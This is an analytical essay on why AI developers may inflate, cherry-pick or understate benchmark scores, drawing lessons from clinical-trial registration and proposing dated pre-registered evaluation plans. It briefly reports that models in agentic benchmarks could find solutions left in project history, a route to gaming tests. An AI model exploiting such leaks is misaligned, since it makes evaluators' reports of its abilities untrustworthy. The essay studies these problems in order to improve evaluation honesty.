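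Raman and colleagues found that the top of the LMArena leaderboard has become more crowded, which makes overtaking easier and so strengthens the incentive to train for the test. They also found that usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, has spread across more developers. If customers no longer concentrate on a single leader, first place may be worth less, which would weaken the incentive.

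### When steeper rewards help

In Chen and colleagues' model, a bigger gap in rewards makes a race more likely. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, because their contestants have a choice between two kinds of effort. Creative effort, such as inventing a new method, improves the model in general. Mechanistic effort, such as trying thousands of settings, improves only its fit to the contest. The expected score is

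μ = ν(a, θ) + ξ(b),

where a is creative effort, b is mechanistic effort and θ is the contestant's skill. Skill makes creative effort more productive but has no effect on mechanistic effort. Contestants receive a prize for their rank and a private benefit from a good score, and they pay for their total effort.

Some mechanistic effort is normal in any project, so Qiu and colleagues compare each contestant with the same person working without prizes. Contestants are "benchmark hacking" if they respond to the contest with more mechanistic effort but no more creative effort. Qiu and colleagues prove that the least skilled contestants always do this, because creative work would gain them so little that they put all their extra effort into tuning. More skilled contestants also increase their creative effort, so they don't count as hacking.

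Steeper prizes reduce the number of contestants who hack. Prizes of 6, 4, 3 and 0, for example, are steeper than prizes of 6, 5, 4 and 3, because each step up the ranking is worth at least as much and some steps are worth more. Steeper prizes lead everyone to aim for a higher score. Because tuning alone has diminishing returns, some contestants who would only have tuned begin to do creative work as well.

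Steeper prizes don't necessarily make scores more honest, though. Contestants who keep hacking tune even more. Many skilled contestants also tune more than they would without a contest, which still raises their scores above what their models could achieve elsewhere. They avoid being labelled hackers only because they also do more creative work. A later version of the paper adds that AI tools make tuning easier. Without competition, this enlarges the group of people who only tune.

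Qiu and colleagues tested their theory on contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction model, and report that the evidence supports it. In the earlier version of their paper, they inferred effort from how scores changed over time, taking steady improvement as a sign of creative work and erratic results as a sign of tuning. In the later version, they classified the techniques used in about 1,500 published programs from 28 contests. Only about 3% of entries had published code, and the contestants who published it may not be typical.

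An AI launch also differs from a Kaggle contest because Kaggle scores everyone on hidden data, while a developer that tests its own model can choose the settings and leave out results. Doing so takes far less work than either kind of effort. Steeper rewards can encourage real progress only if developers can't raise their scores in these easier ways.

### What keeps developers honest

Repeat customers can make honest scores more profitable than inflated ones. Suppose an inflated score earns a developer an extra 10 at launch but loses it 2 in every later quarter as disappointed customers leave, and the developer values each quarter's income at 90% of the previous one's. The losses add up to 18 if the damage is permanent, which outweighs the gain, but only about 6 if customers forget after a year, which leaves inflation profitable. New models appear so often that buyers may judge each one afresh,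 which would make inflation more profitable.

People also learn slowly from experience. Participants in Erlei and colleagues' experiment found out after every decision whether it was right, but their estimates of the share of lemons barely improved. They overestimated the share when there were few lemons and underestimated it when there were many.

Free trials protect buyers against large exaggerations. If a company tries a model on 50 of its own tasks and the model solves 70% of them, the result has a standard error of about 6.5 points. The company would probably notice if the developer's score overstated performance on this kind of work by 20 points, but not by 3. An inflated score can still get a model a trial, even if it rarely wins the contract.

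Rivals have the skills to check a score and a financial reason to do so. In the two-developer game, a developer that exposed an inflater would win back 10. But with ten equal developers, the nine victims would recover only about 1.1 each, so each may wait for another to pay for the check. A developer that also inflates has reason to keep quiet, since its rival could retaliate. Readers will also discount an accusation from a competitor, as the dispute over Cohere's research on Chatbot Arena showed.

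A developer can also repair a test instead of accusing anyone. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, describes weaknesses in all four agentic benchmarks it used. Models could find solutions in the project history left inside the test environment or on the web. Poolside removed the history, reported only scores from the repaired versions and offered its fixes to the benchmarks' organizers. It also checked its runs with an AI judge and by hand, and found no significant cheating.

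Poolside's scores might look worse than those of rivals that used the unrepaired tests. Sharing the fixes reduces that disadvantage, because rivals that adopt them lose the same shortcut. Honesty here also serves Poolside's interests, which makes the example more promising than one that depends on goodwill. But Poolside did the check for cheating itself, so an outsider would need the logs to confirm the result.

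The penalty L in the two-developer game is reputational loss, which critics can impose only if they notice a gap and rule out innocent explanations for it. Epoch AI, for example, could not identify the cause of a 10-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If outsiders notice half of all inflated scores and can rule out other explanations for a quarter of those, the effective probability of detection is 12.5%. With a loss of 30, the expected penalty is under 4. At that probability, the loss would have to exceed 80 to deter inflation worth 10.

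The chance of being caught is highest for false numbers, which a rerun can expose, and lowest for withheld results. Competition should therefore harm the completeness of developers' reports most and the accuracy of their scores least. Epoch AI's comparison on GPQA Diamond fits the prediction about accuracy, but the prediction about completeness is hard to test.

### When a low score is worth more

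*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito, Zhang and Ansari, 2026) describes benchmarks as the main instruments for measuring, comparing and governing AI. When a high score on a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, triggers safety obligations, a developer can save money by scoring low.

Now suppose each model in the two-developer game is dangerous enough to require safeguards that cost 10. If both developers report this honestly, each gets 40 from its half of the market. If both understate the danger and face an expected penalty of 6, each gets 44. They gain as a group by understating the danger, while the public bears the risk. Inflated scores leave them worse off as a group, so they would benefit from a rule against inflation that bound them both. Companies might therefore cooperate to stop inflated coding scores but can't be relied on to police each other's hazard tests.

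Customers do little to keep developers honest either. A business that uses a model for accounting will never find out that the model can give dangerous information about viruses, and some customers would welcome fewer refusals. A rival that has spent money on its own safeguards has a reason to complain about a developer that hasn't, but it may be unable to run the test without hazardous material or a version of the model without filters.

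A developer can understate a model's ability without reporting a false number. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 30% of attempts, it scores 30% on a test that allows one attempt. If the test allows ten independent attempts and requires only one success, the score rises to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If obligations begin at 50%, they apply only under the second method. Low reasoning effort, a poor harness or production filters would also reduce the score.

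Developers have less incentive to score low on a test of a dangerous ability when customers will pay for that ability. Companies that want to find flaws in their own software may have seen GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench as a reason to use it. Few customers will pay for knowledge of biological weapons, so developers have more reason to understate those scores. The reproduction gap has the opposite meaning in tests of dangerous abilities, because an independent score well above the developer's own may mean that the developer tested too weakly.

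## What registration did for the honesty of clinical trials

Withholding results should be the form of dishonesty that most tempts competing AI developers, because outsiders are least likely to catch it. Medicine has dealt with the same problem for decades. Drug companies also test their own products, and doctors learn about many of those tests from journals, which have printed far more successes than failures. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts his worst case, in which journals would contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance.

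Medicine's main remedy is registration, which means lodging a dated plan for a trial where others can later compare it with the report.

### What journals left out about antidepressants

Counting missing trials requires a list that includes them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one, because a company seeking approval for a drug must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in its application. The company must also specify its methods in advance, report the results they produce, and give the agency's statisticians the raw data to check.

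Turner, Matthews and colleagues used the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants to identify 74 trials with 12,564 patients, then looked for each trial in the journals (*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, 2008).

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Journal article agreed | Journal article claimed success anyway | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
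| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared successful. The FDA counted 38 of 74 trials (51%) as successful.

The 11 articles that contradicted the FDA covered trials that had each failed on the primary outcome, the measure that the company had named in advance as the main test of the drug. Nine articles left that result out, two gave it less prominence, and all 11 instead highlighted another result that looked good. Replacing the primary outcome with another one without saying so is called outcome switching.

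Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, meaning the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, so the drugs did work, but the journals exaggerated the benefit by about a third. In the FDA's data for the published trials alone, the average was 0.37. That makes it possible to split the exaggeration into two parts:

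0.41 − 0.31 = (0.37 − 0.31) + (0.41 − 0.37) = 0.06 + 0.04.

Missing trials therefore account for roughly 60% of it, and the way the articles presented the remaining trials for about 40%.

The study could not determine whether companies had not submitted their failures or editors had turned them down. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, because a rule that binds only companies won't change what editors prefer to publish.

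### How registration works

Before the first patient enrolls, the trial's sponsor (the company, university or agency in charge) creates an entry in a public registry. The entry gives the trial's purpose and design, who may take part, and the primary and secondary outcomes. The largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, was created under a 1997 US law and opened in 2000. It keeps old versions of each entry, so anyone can see the plan as it stood when the trial began.

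Naming the primary outcome in advance stops the sponsor from picking a winner afterwards. Suppose a useless treatment is tested on 14 outcomes, and each has a 2.5% chance of coming out significantly in its favor. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one apparent success is

1 − 0.975¹⁴ ≈ 30%.

If the sponsor names a single outcome beforehand, the chance is 2.5%. Outcomes in a real trial tend to be correlated, which lowers the 30%, but a sponsor can also choose among time points and ways of handling patients who drop out, which raises it.

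Each entry has a number, so a reader can match a journal article to its plan even if the title and list of authors have changed.

At first, many sponsors didn't register their trials. In 2004, an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its members would no longer publish trials that had not been registered in advance. The rule took effect in 2005, and registrations rose by 73% in five months of that year. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) describe this change in a follow-up to the antidepressant study with the same main title.

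The journals' rule covered only plans, so a sponsor could still register a trial and never report the results. A 2007 US law therefore required sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not a journal published them. Results are due within a year of the last patient's final visit for the primary outcome. People disagreed about which trials the law covered until January 2017, when a regulation known as the Final Rule settled the question and specified fines of more than $10,000 a day. The first results under the clarified rules were due in January 2018. In February 2020, a federal court extended the reporting requirement to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017.

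### Newer antidepressants

To see whether reporting had improved, Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, journals reported seven (47%) accurately and did not publish six. The remaining two were published only in a combined article, which reached a positive result by treating dropouts differently from the original plan. For the older drugs, by a slightly revised count, journals had accurately reported only 4 of 37 unsuccessful trials (11%). Journals exaggerated the average effect size by 0.05 for the newer drugs, down from 0.10 for the older ones.

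The study's list of trials offers some evidence that registration helped. All 22 trials listed with a registry number were published in some form, and the six that were never published are listed without one. Among the unsuccessful trials, journals accurately reported six of the eight with a number, compared with one of the seven without.

But five of the six missing trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, and a company probably makes such decisions for all its trials at once. The trials without numbers are probably also older on average, so a general change in habits could produce the same pattern. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role, but point out that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have led to much of the improvement anyway.

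### From 17 successes in 30 trials to 2 in 25

The most striking numbers in favor of registration come from heart research. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They included only expensive trials because nearly all of these get published, so unpublished trials are unlikely to explain any trend.

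The first four rows of the table are their results. The last two come from sorting the primary outcomes they list into clinical events, such as deaths and strokes, and indirect measures, such as blood pressure or artery width.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
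| Compared the treatment with a placebo | 18 (60%) | 16 (64%) |
| Benefit, where the outcome was a clinical event | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Benefit, where the outcome was an indirect measure | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |

The evidence contradicts some other explanations for the drop in successes. The later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since about the same share used a placebo. They relied less on indirect measures, which are easier to improve than survival, but successes also fell sharply among trials that measured clinical events.

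Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Registration may have kept researchers from presenting these benefits as the main result. If those 12 trials don't include the two real successes, researchers free to choose their outcome could have claimed success in 14 of the 25 trials, or 56%, almost exactly the earlier rate.

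The causal claim is still weak. None of the earlier trials had registered before publication and all of the later ones had, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Ordinary heart care also improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help.

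The treatments also differed between the earlier and later trials. Five of the later trials tested hormone therapy, and none found a benefit. If hormones don't protect the heart, an honestly reported trial in 1985 would have found no benefit either. The 25 results are also not fully independent, because they come from 19 grants.

Timing is also a problem, because "registered before publication" is a much looser standard than "registered before enrollment". By Kaplan and Irvin's dates, 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, and only one of those 18 showed a benefit. Registering partway through could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes once they saw the data, but it can't have shaped the original plans. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow them to infer a cause. Their numbers are consistent with registration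 having curbed outcome switching, but also with large heart trials having become more rigorous and having tested less effective treatments.

### Outcome switching after registration

Registration makes outcome switching visible only to someone who compares the article with the plan. In late 2015, a team at Oxford did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) reports that the trials had pre-specified an average of 1.4 primary and 12.2 secondary outcomes each. The articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without disclosing the additions.

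Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy. That figure overstates the problem, because a single undeclared extra measure counted as a discrepancy. Thirteen trials (19%) failed more seriously by leaving out a primary outcome altogether. An earlier review of 27 similar studies, which Goldacre and colleagues cite, found that in the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in primary outcomes. Eight of those studies examined the effect on the results, and in half the trials the discrepancy favored significant findings.

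On the other hand, the test was easy to pass. Researchers often have good reasons to change an outcome, and the team counted any change as correct if the article disclosed it, even in just a sentence or two.

The team wrote a letter to the journal about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 of theirs. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, but after an average of 150 days. The *New England Journal* said it used its own judgment about which outcomes to report, and *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results. The *New England Journal* had some reason for confidence, since its articles correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes. But all five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that requires authors to declare every change of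 outcome.

Researchers still commonly switched outcomes ten years after the journals made registration compulsory, because the rule penalized those who failed to register a plan, but hardly anyone penalized those who registered one and then departed from it. Checking a trial took the Oxford team between one and seven hours, which is little compared with the effort of running one, but no editor or reviewer had a clear duty to do it. Even when outsiders did the checking for free, most of their corrections never reached the journals' readers.

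### Late and missing results

Compliance with the duty to post results is easier to check than outcome switching, because a computer can compare the due date with the submission date. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) did this for all 4,209 trials they could identify as due under the Final Rule by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 trials (40.9%), and either on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%). Compliance had stopped improving in mid-2018.

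Companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-commercial sponsors outside the US government, after adjustment for the trial's phase, the number of trials the sponsor had registered and other differences. The US government had the worst record, with 31.4% of its trials reported on time. Sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few. Much of the failure therefore looks like poor administration, not concealment, although readers lose the results either way.

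A result missing from the registry may be available elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) followed 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had results in the registry, but 81% had reported results somewhere within five years. Just 64% were registered before they started.

The law may have helped even without enforcement. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about 90% of the universities' completed trials in the US registry had no results there in October 2020. US law, as the study applied it, covered only four of the completed trials. Among the trials that DeVito and colleagues studied, all of which the law covered, 36% had no results in the registry. The comparison is rough, since British universities had less reason to use an American website and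 may have published in journals instead.

Enforcement has barely begun. The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. That is somewhat better than the 36% in 2019, though the two analyses define their samples differently. The agency had just sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more formal notices in October, to Duchesnay and Addex.

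Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2200 Sponsors* gives the current maximum fine as $15,107 a day, which comes to about $5.5 million for a year's delay. But the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page showed no fine against any of the first eight recipients. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the FDA rejected a petition to impose fines but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings. In the two-developer game, this means the law allows a large L, but the chance of paying it has so far been close to zero.

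The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that ranks sponsors and lists overdue trials, because the FDA did not publicly track compliance. The institute was still updating the site in November 2026.

Delays also affect the trials behind approved drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the average time to posting results exceeded the one-year limit. Europe has a similar rule, and *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026) puts on-time reporting there at 48% and says the European Medicines Agency is introducing new enforcement measures.

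### Registered reports

Unlike registration or the duty to post results, registered reports change what editors prefer to publish. The journal decides whether to accept a study from its question and methods, before the researchers collect any data. A disappointing result can't lead the journal to reject the study, so the researchers have less reason to hide the result or make it look better than it is.

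Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports. With only 71 reports, the 44% figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, far too little to explain the 52-point gap.

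Researchers chose which format to use, so the two groups may differ in other ways. They may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, or to recheck findings they doubt. Suppose both groups tested hypotheses equally likely to be true, and that 44% is the true success rate. For every 96 positive results in ordinary articles there should then be about 122 negative ones, but only 4 appear. Researchers and editors would have had to leave 97% of the failures unpublished or recast them as successes. The equivalent figure for the older antidepressants was 92% (33 of 36), so 97% is conceivable, but it is high enough to suggest that the choice of hypotheses explains part of the difference.

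By late 2021, more than 300 journals offered the format, but Turner and colleagues noted that few major medical journals had taken it up.

### Five conditions

Five conditions help explain where these arrangements worked: a gatekeeper with the power to refuse something, an identifiable unit, a public record, someone who compares the plan with the report, and a penalty. The FDA's review of new drugs came closest to meeting all five.

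| Condition | FDA drug review | Journals' rule of 2005 | US duty to post results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | FDA, which can refuse approval | Editors, who can refuse publication | None |
| Identifiable unit | Each trial in the application | Trial with a registry number | Trial with a registry number |
| Public record | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison of plan and report | FDA statisticians | Seldom | Outside trackers, for deadlines only |
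| Penalty | No approval | Rejection for not registering, rarely for switching | Large fines, none on the FDA's list |

The gatekeeper seems to matter most for getting plans registered. ClinicalTrials.gov had been open for years before journals required registration, and registrations jumped only when researchers who didn't register could lose a publication. The FDA had similar power over companies, which is why its files contained the antidepressant trials that journals never published.

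Those files also show why the record has to be easy for the public to read. The FDA knew the results of all 74 trials, while doctors were reading about only 51 of them. For eight of the 12 drugs, Turner's team had to get the reviews from colleagues who had obtained them through freedom-of-information requests.

Comparison and penalties depend on each other. The Oxford team compared plans with reports but could not make journals print corrections. The FDA can impose fines but has usually sent reminders instead. Publicity may partly substitute for fines, particularly for large sponsors that care about their ranking, though nobody has measured how much it adds.

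Registration depends on having an identifiable unit to register, which is easy to overlook because medicine already has one in the trial. A trial needs patients, hospitals and months of work, so many people know that it took place. Anyone who wants to register AI evaluations has to create such a unit first, because a developer can run a benchmark in an afternoon and delete the result.

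## How to fix an AI evaluation plan in advance

It would probably be best for developers to register an evaluation plan for each model launch, because they can't hide the release of a product they want to sell. If every launch came with a dated plan, readers could notice when one was missing and compare the others with the published scores.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a format that can be adapted for AI evaluation plans. It was designed for researchers who train models to predict outcomes, such as who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The researcher fills in one form before training and another before the final test. An AI developer could split its launch plan the same way, because it knows which abilities it wants to measure weeks before it knows exactly which version of the model it will sell.

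### The procedure

1. Choose the primary benchmarks several weeks before the launch, explain the choice, and lodge it. Three or four are enough, since each extra one adds another chance of a lucky lead.
2. Freeze the model and take its fingerprint. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the model produces a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the model from the string.
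3. Fix the harness, prompt, reasoning effort, number of attempts and number of runs.
4. Decide how to test rivals' models, including the version, harness and effort level for each.
5. Write rules for repeating runs and excluding questions.
6. Lodge the fingerprint, settings and rules with someone outside the company who records the date.
7. Run the tests, publish every listed result and explain every deviation.

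Developers still need trial runs to find settings that suit a model. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, calls these runs "capability elicitation experiments" and groups them with protocol design. The runs should come before step 6 and use questions that are not on the final test.

The rules for exclusions matter because tests often go wrong. For example, OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems. If a model solves 70% of 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have solved. A plan can require the developer to publish both limits.

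Anyone can check the fingerprint of a model with downloadable weights, but an auditor needs access to the developer's servers to check a closed model's. The fingerprint should be taken from the version that customers will use, which may be a compressed copy of the one the developer trained. It should also cover the standing instructions, the filters and any fallback model, since changing these can change the score even if the weights stay the same.

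### A sample plan

Suppose a company is about to launch a model called Heron 2. Its main rival is Kestrel 5.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dates | Benchmarks lodged March 2; model, settings and rules lodged March 23; launch March 30 |
| Model | Heron 2, fingerprint beginning 7f3a, the version customers will get |
| Primary benchmarks | Science (200 questions), coding (500 tasks), customer service (300 tasks) |
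| Reason for the choice | The company reported all three for Heron 1, which scored between 55% and 75% |
| Settings | Default effort, one attempt per question, a public harness |
| Runs | Four on science, reported as a mean; one on each of the others |
| Rival | Kestrel 5 at its default effort, in the same harness, with the same number of runs |
| Failed connections | Retry three times, then count the answer as wrong |
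| Exclusions | None once a run has started |
| Claim of a lead in coding | Only if the gap exceeds 4 points |
| Report | All six scores, every run and every deviation, on launch day |

The 4-point rule comes from the sampling error. If both models solve about 70% of the coding tasks and their answers have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap is

√[2 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500] ≈ 2.05 points,

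and 1.96 times that is 4 points.

Suppose the company decides at the last minute to sell a cheaper version of Heron 2. The new version's fingerprint begins b91c, so an auditor can see that the scores came from a different model. With a plan like this, OpenAI's o3 preview and the o3 it released four months later would have had different fingerprints.

Suppose Heron 2 scores 61% on customer service, down from Heron 1's 64%, and the company leaves that test out of its launch post. The company promised six scores in its plan, but the post contains four. Anyone who compares the two can see the omission in a minute, without guessing what the company might have tested.

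Suppose the four science runs produce 79.0%, 80.0%, 80.5% and 82.5%, and the company advertises 82.5%. Because the plan promised the mean (80.5%) and all four results, a reader knows to ask for the other three.

A plan exposes omissions more easily than lies. If the company falsely claimed that its four runs averaged 82.5%, its report would still match the plan. An outsider could run the evaluation four more times, but the gap between the two averages would have a standard error of about 1 point, so the outsider would have only about an even chance of detecting a 2-point exaggeration. The logs of the original runs would be better evidence.

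### What existing proposals require

Several groups have proposed rules for planning or reporting AI evaluations. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for any kind of AI evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets out a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks, in January 2026.

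| Proposal | Before the results | After the results |
|---|---|---|
| Hofman and colleagues | Two dated forms, one before training and one before testing | Report on all planned analyses and any departures |
| Carro and colleagues (PREP-Eval) | Dated plan with goals, methods and analysis | Final report that explains deviations |
| McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | No plan required | Detailed report, including whether the developer registered its conditions for being wrong |
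| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | Analyses chosen in advance, one fixed model version | Effect sizes with confidence intervals |
| NIST (AI 800-2 draft) | Clear objectives and a choice of benchmarks | Voluntary practices for analysis and reporting |

Hofman and colleagues' forms are the most detailed about choices that can change a result. Before training, the researcher has to name the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the methods for comparison. Hofman and colleagues show why the measure matters by citing earlier work on predicting how often people will share a social media post. The model was right almost 100% of the time when it predicted whether a post would get at least ten shares, but explained only about 35% of the variation when it predicted the number of shares.

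Researchers tried the forms on six doctoral students, who had to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to a choice. Three said they would go back to the test data after a disappointing test result, which would make any later score misleadingly optimistic unless they disclosed it. Six students are too few to estimate how common this is, but all six had just used a procedure designed to prevent it, so filling in a form evidently doesn't guarantee that people understand its purpose.

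PREP-Eval comes closest to a complete procedure for a launch. It has six phases, with registration at the end of the third and a report on deviations at the end of the last. Carro and colleagues wrote it partly because earlier recommendations to register AI evaluations, including RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), gave few details on how to do so. They also suggest deciding in advance which tests will track progress during development and which are only for the finished model. They illustrate the protocol with six cases, but five are existing studies rewritten in the new format and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases show that the format can describe many evaluations, but they don't show that it makes developers report more honestly.

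The guidelines for randomized trials set a stricter standard of evidence than most benchmark reports, requiring a significance level of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new claims about cause and effect. At that level, Heron 2 would need a coding lead of 5.8 points instead of 4. In November 2026, NIST released a draft on the same kind of experiment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which is open for comment until February 22.

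NIST's announcement of AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes preliminary practices for setting objectives, running tests and reporting results. According to a project page on the funding site Manifund, the draft compares documenting criteria in advance to preregistration in science. But the practices are voluntary, so a developer can ignore them without consequence unless a customer or regulator requires them.

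### Three model reports against STREAM

Only one of STREAM's 28 criteria mentions registration. Developers meet it by stating what evidence would disprove their conclusions about the model and whether they registered those conditions in advance. Registration is useful for tests of dangerous abilities, where people often disagree about what a score means. If a developer commits beforehand to treating a score above expert level as a reason for stronger safeguards, it can't easily decide afterwards that such a score is harmless.

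*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found that 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more tests in the reports, and eight were fully met by one or more. Each individual test met fewer criteria. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google's at most 5 of 19.

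No report met the other seven criteria. None fully described how the developer had drawn out the model's abilities, and none stated concrete conditions that would disprove its conclusions. Readers therefore could not tell whether the companies had chosen their interpretation before or after seeing the scores.

These results are from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the companies could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, chose these reports because they were among the most detailed, so typical reports were probably worse. Whether a report meets a criterion is partly subjective, but two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, and the companies had a chance to object.

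The choice of answer format can determine whether a model appears to have improved. OpenAI's report gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, using a format with one correct option per question. When SecureBio, which created the test, required models to find every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a difference of nine points. SecureBio recommended the harder format only after OpenAI's report came out, so this isn't evidence of manipulation. A registered plan would have shown that OpenAI chose the format before seeing the scores, but it wouldn't have improved the format.

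### When a developer runs the test first

The main objection to registering AI evaluations is that a developer can run the tests privately and register afterwards. It could try twenty benchmarks in a few days, name the five with its best scores as the primary ones, and then follow its plan exactly.

Repeating the tests after registration removes only part of the advantage from picking favorable benchmarks. In the earlier example of two equally good models, picking the best five of twenty benchmarks produced an average lead of 4.4 points. The GPT-5 figures on GPQA Diamond imply that about 30% of the variance in a single run's score comes from randomness in the answers and 70% from which questions happen to be on the test. If that is typical, a second run on the same questions would preserve about 3.1 of the 4.4 points. On new questions, the expected lead would be zero.

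Carro and colleagues argue that public registration discourages this practice because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan, and a developer's private results would then no longer match the revised plan. But a developer willing to rerun the tests would lose little, since a small change to the prompt hardly affects which benchmarks suit its model.

Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards proposal also asks evaluators to record the performance they expect before they run a test. This is useful because a developer whose forecasts were always exact had probably seen the results. Even one that knew its model's true ability would typically miss the result of one GPQA Diamond run by about a point. This check would catch only careless developers, because a careful one could add some error to its forecasts.

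Outside researchers can rule out private runs by registering a plan for models that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did this in a study of p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. After testing 14 existing models, the researchers registered their data, settings and exclusion rules on March 25, 2026. They also defined which future models would count, so they couldn't pick among them later. Six eligible models came out afterwards. A developer can't copy this exactly because it has its own model before anyone else does. Even if it chose its benchmarks before training began, it could still test unfinished versions and change its mind about the launch.

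Another solution is to take the choice of benchmarks away from the developer. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, review economic models in which people who don't know exactly how they will be scored spread their effort more widely. A registry could apply this idea by listing 12 suitable benchmarks and drawing four at random after the model is frozen. If the developer's private runs had gone well on five of the 12, the chance of drawing all four from those five would be 5/495, or about 1%. This prevents selection but not contamination, because the developer could still have trained for all 12.

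### Questions the developer has never seen

A test can prevent both selection and contamination if someone other than the developer holds the questions. Truong and colleagues recommend hiding the questions and answers but publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. The SAT and NIST's long-running test of face recognition software both work this way, and NIST often keeps its face recognition data secret even after the evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST launched a similar program in July 2026, which grades AI models on exclusive data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the program will focus first on large models that process both images and text.

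Test questions are harder to keep secret for AI than for the SAT. Students remember a few questions at most, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers receives every question in full and could save them for training. The developer can promise to delete them, but Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Claude Fable 5 shows that a developer may be unwilling to. Without such a promise, the test has to run somewhere that protects both the questions and the model. NIST announced in March 2026 that it would work with OpenMined, which makes software for evaluations meant to meet the security needs of both the model's developer and the data's owner.

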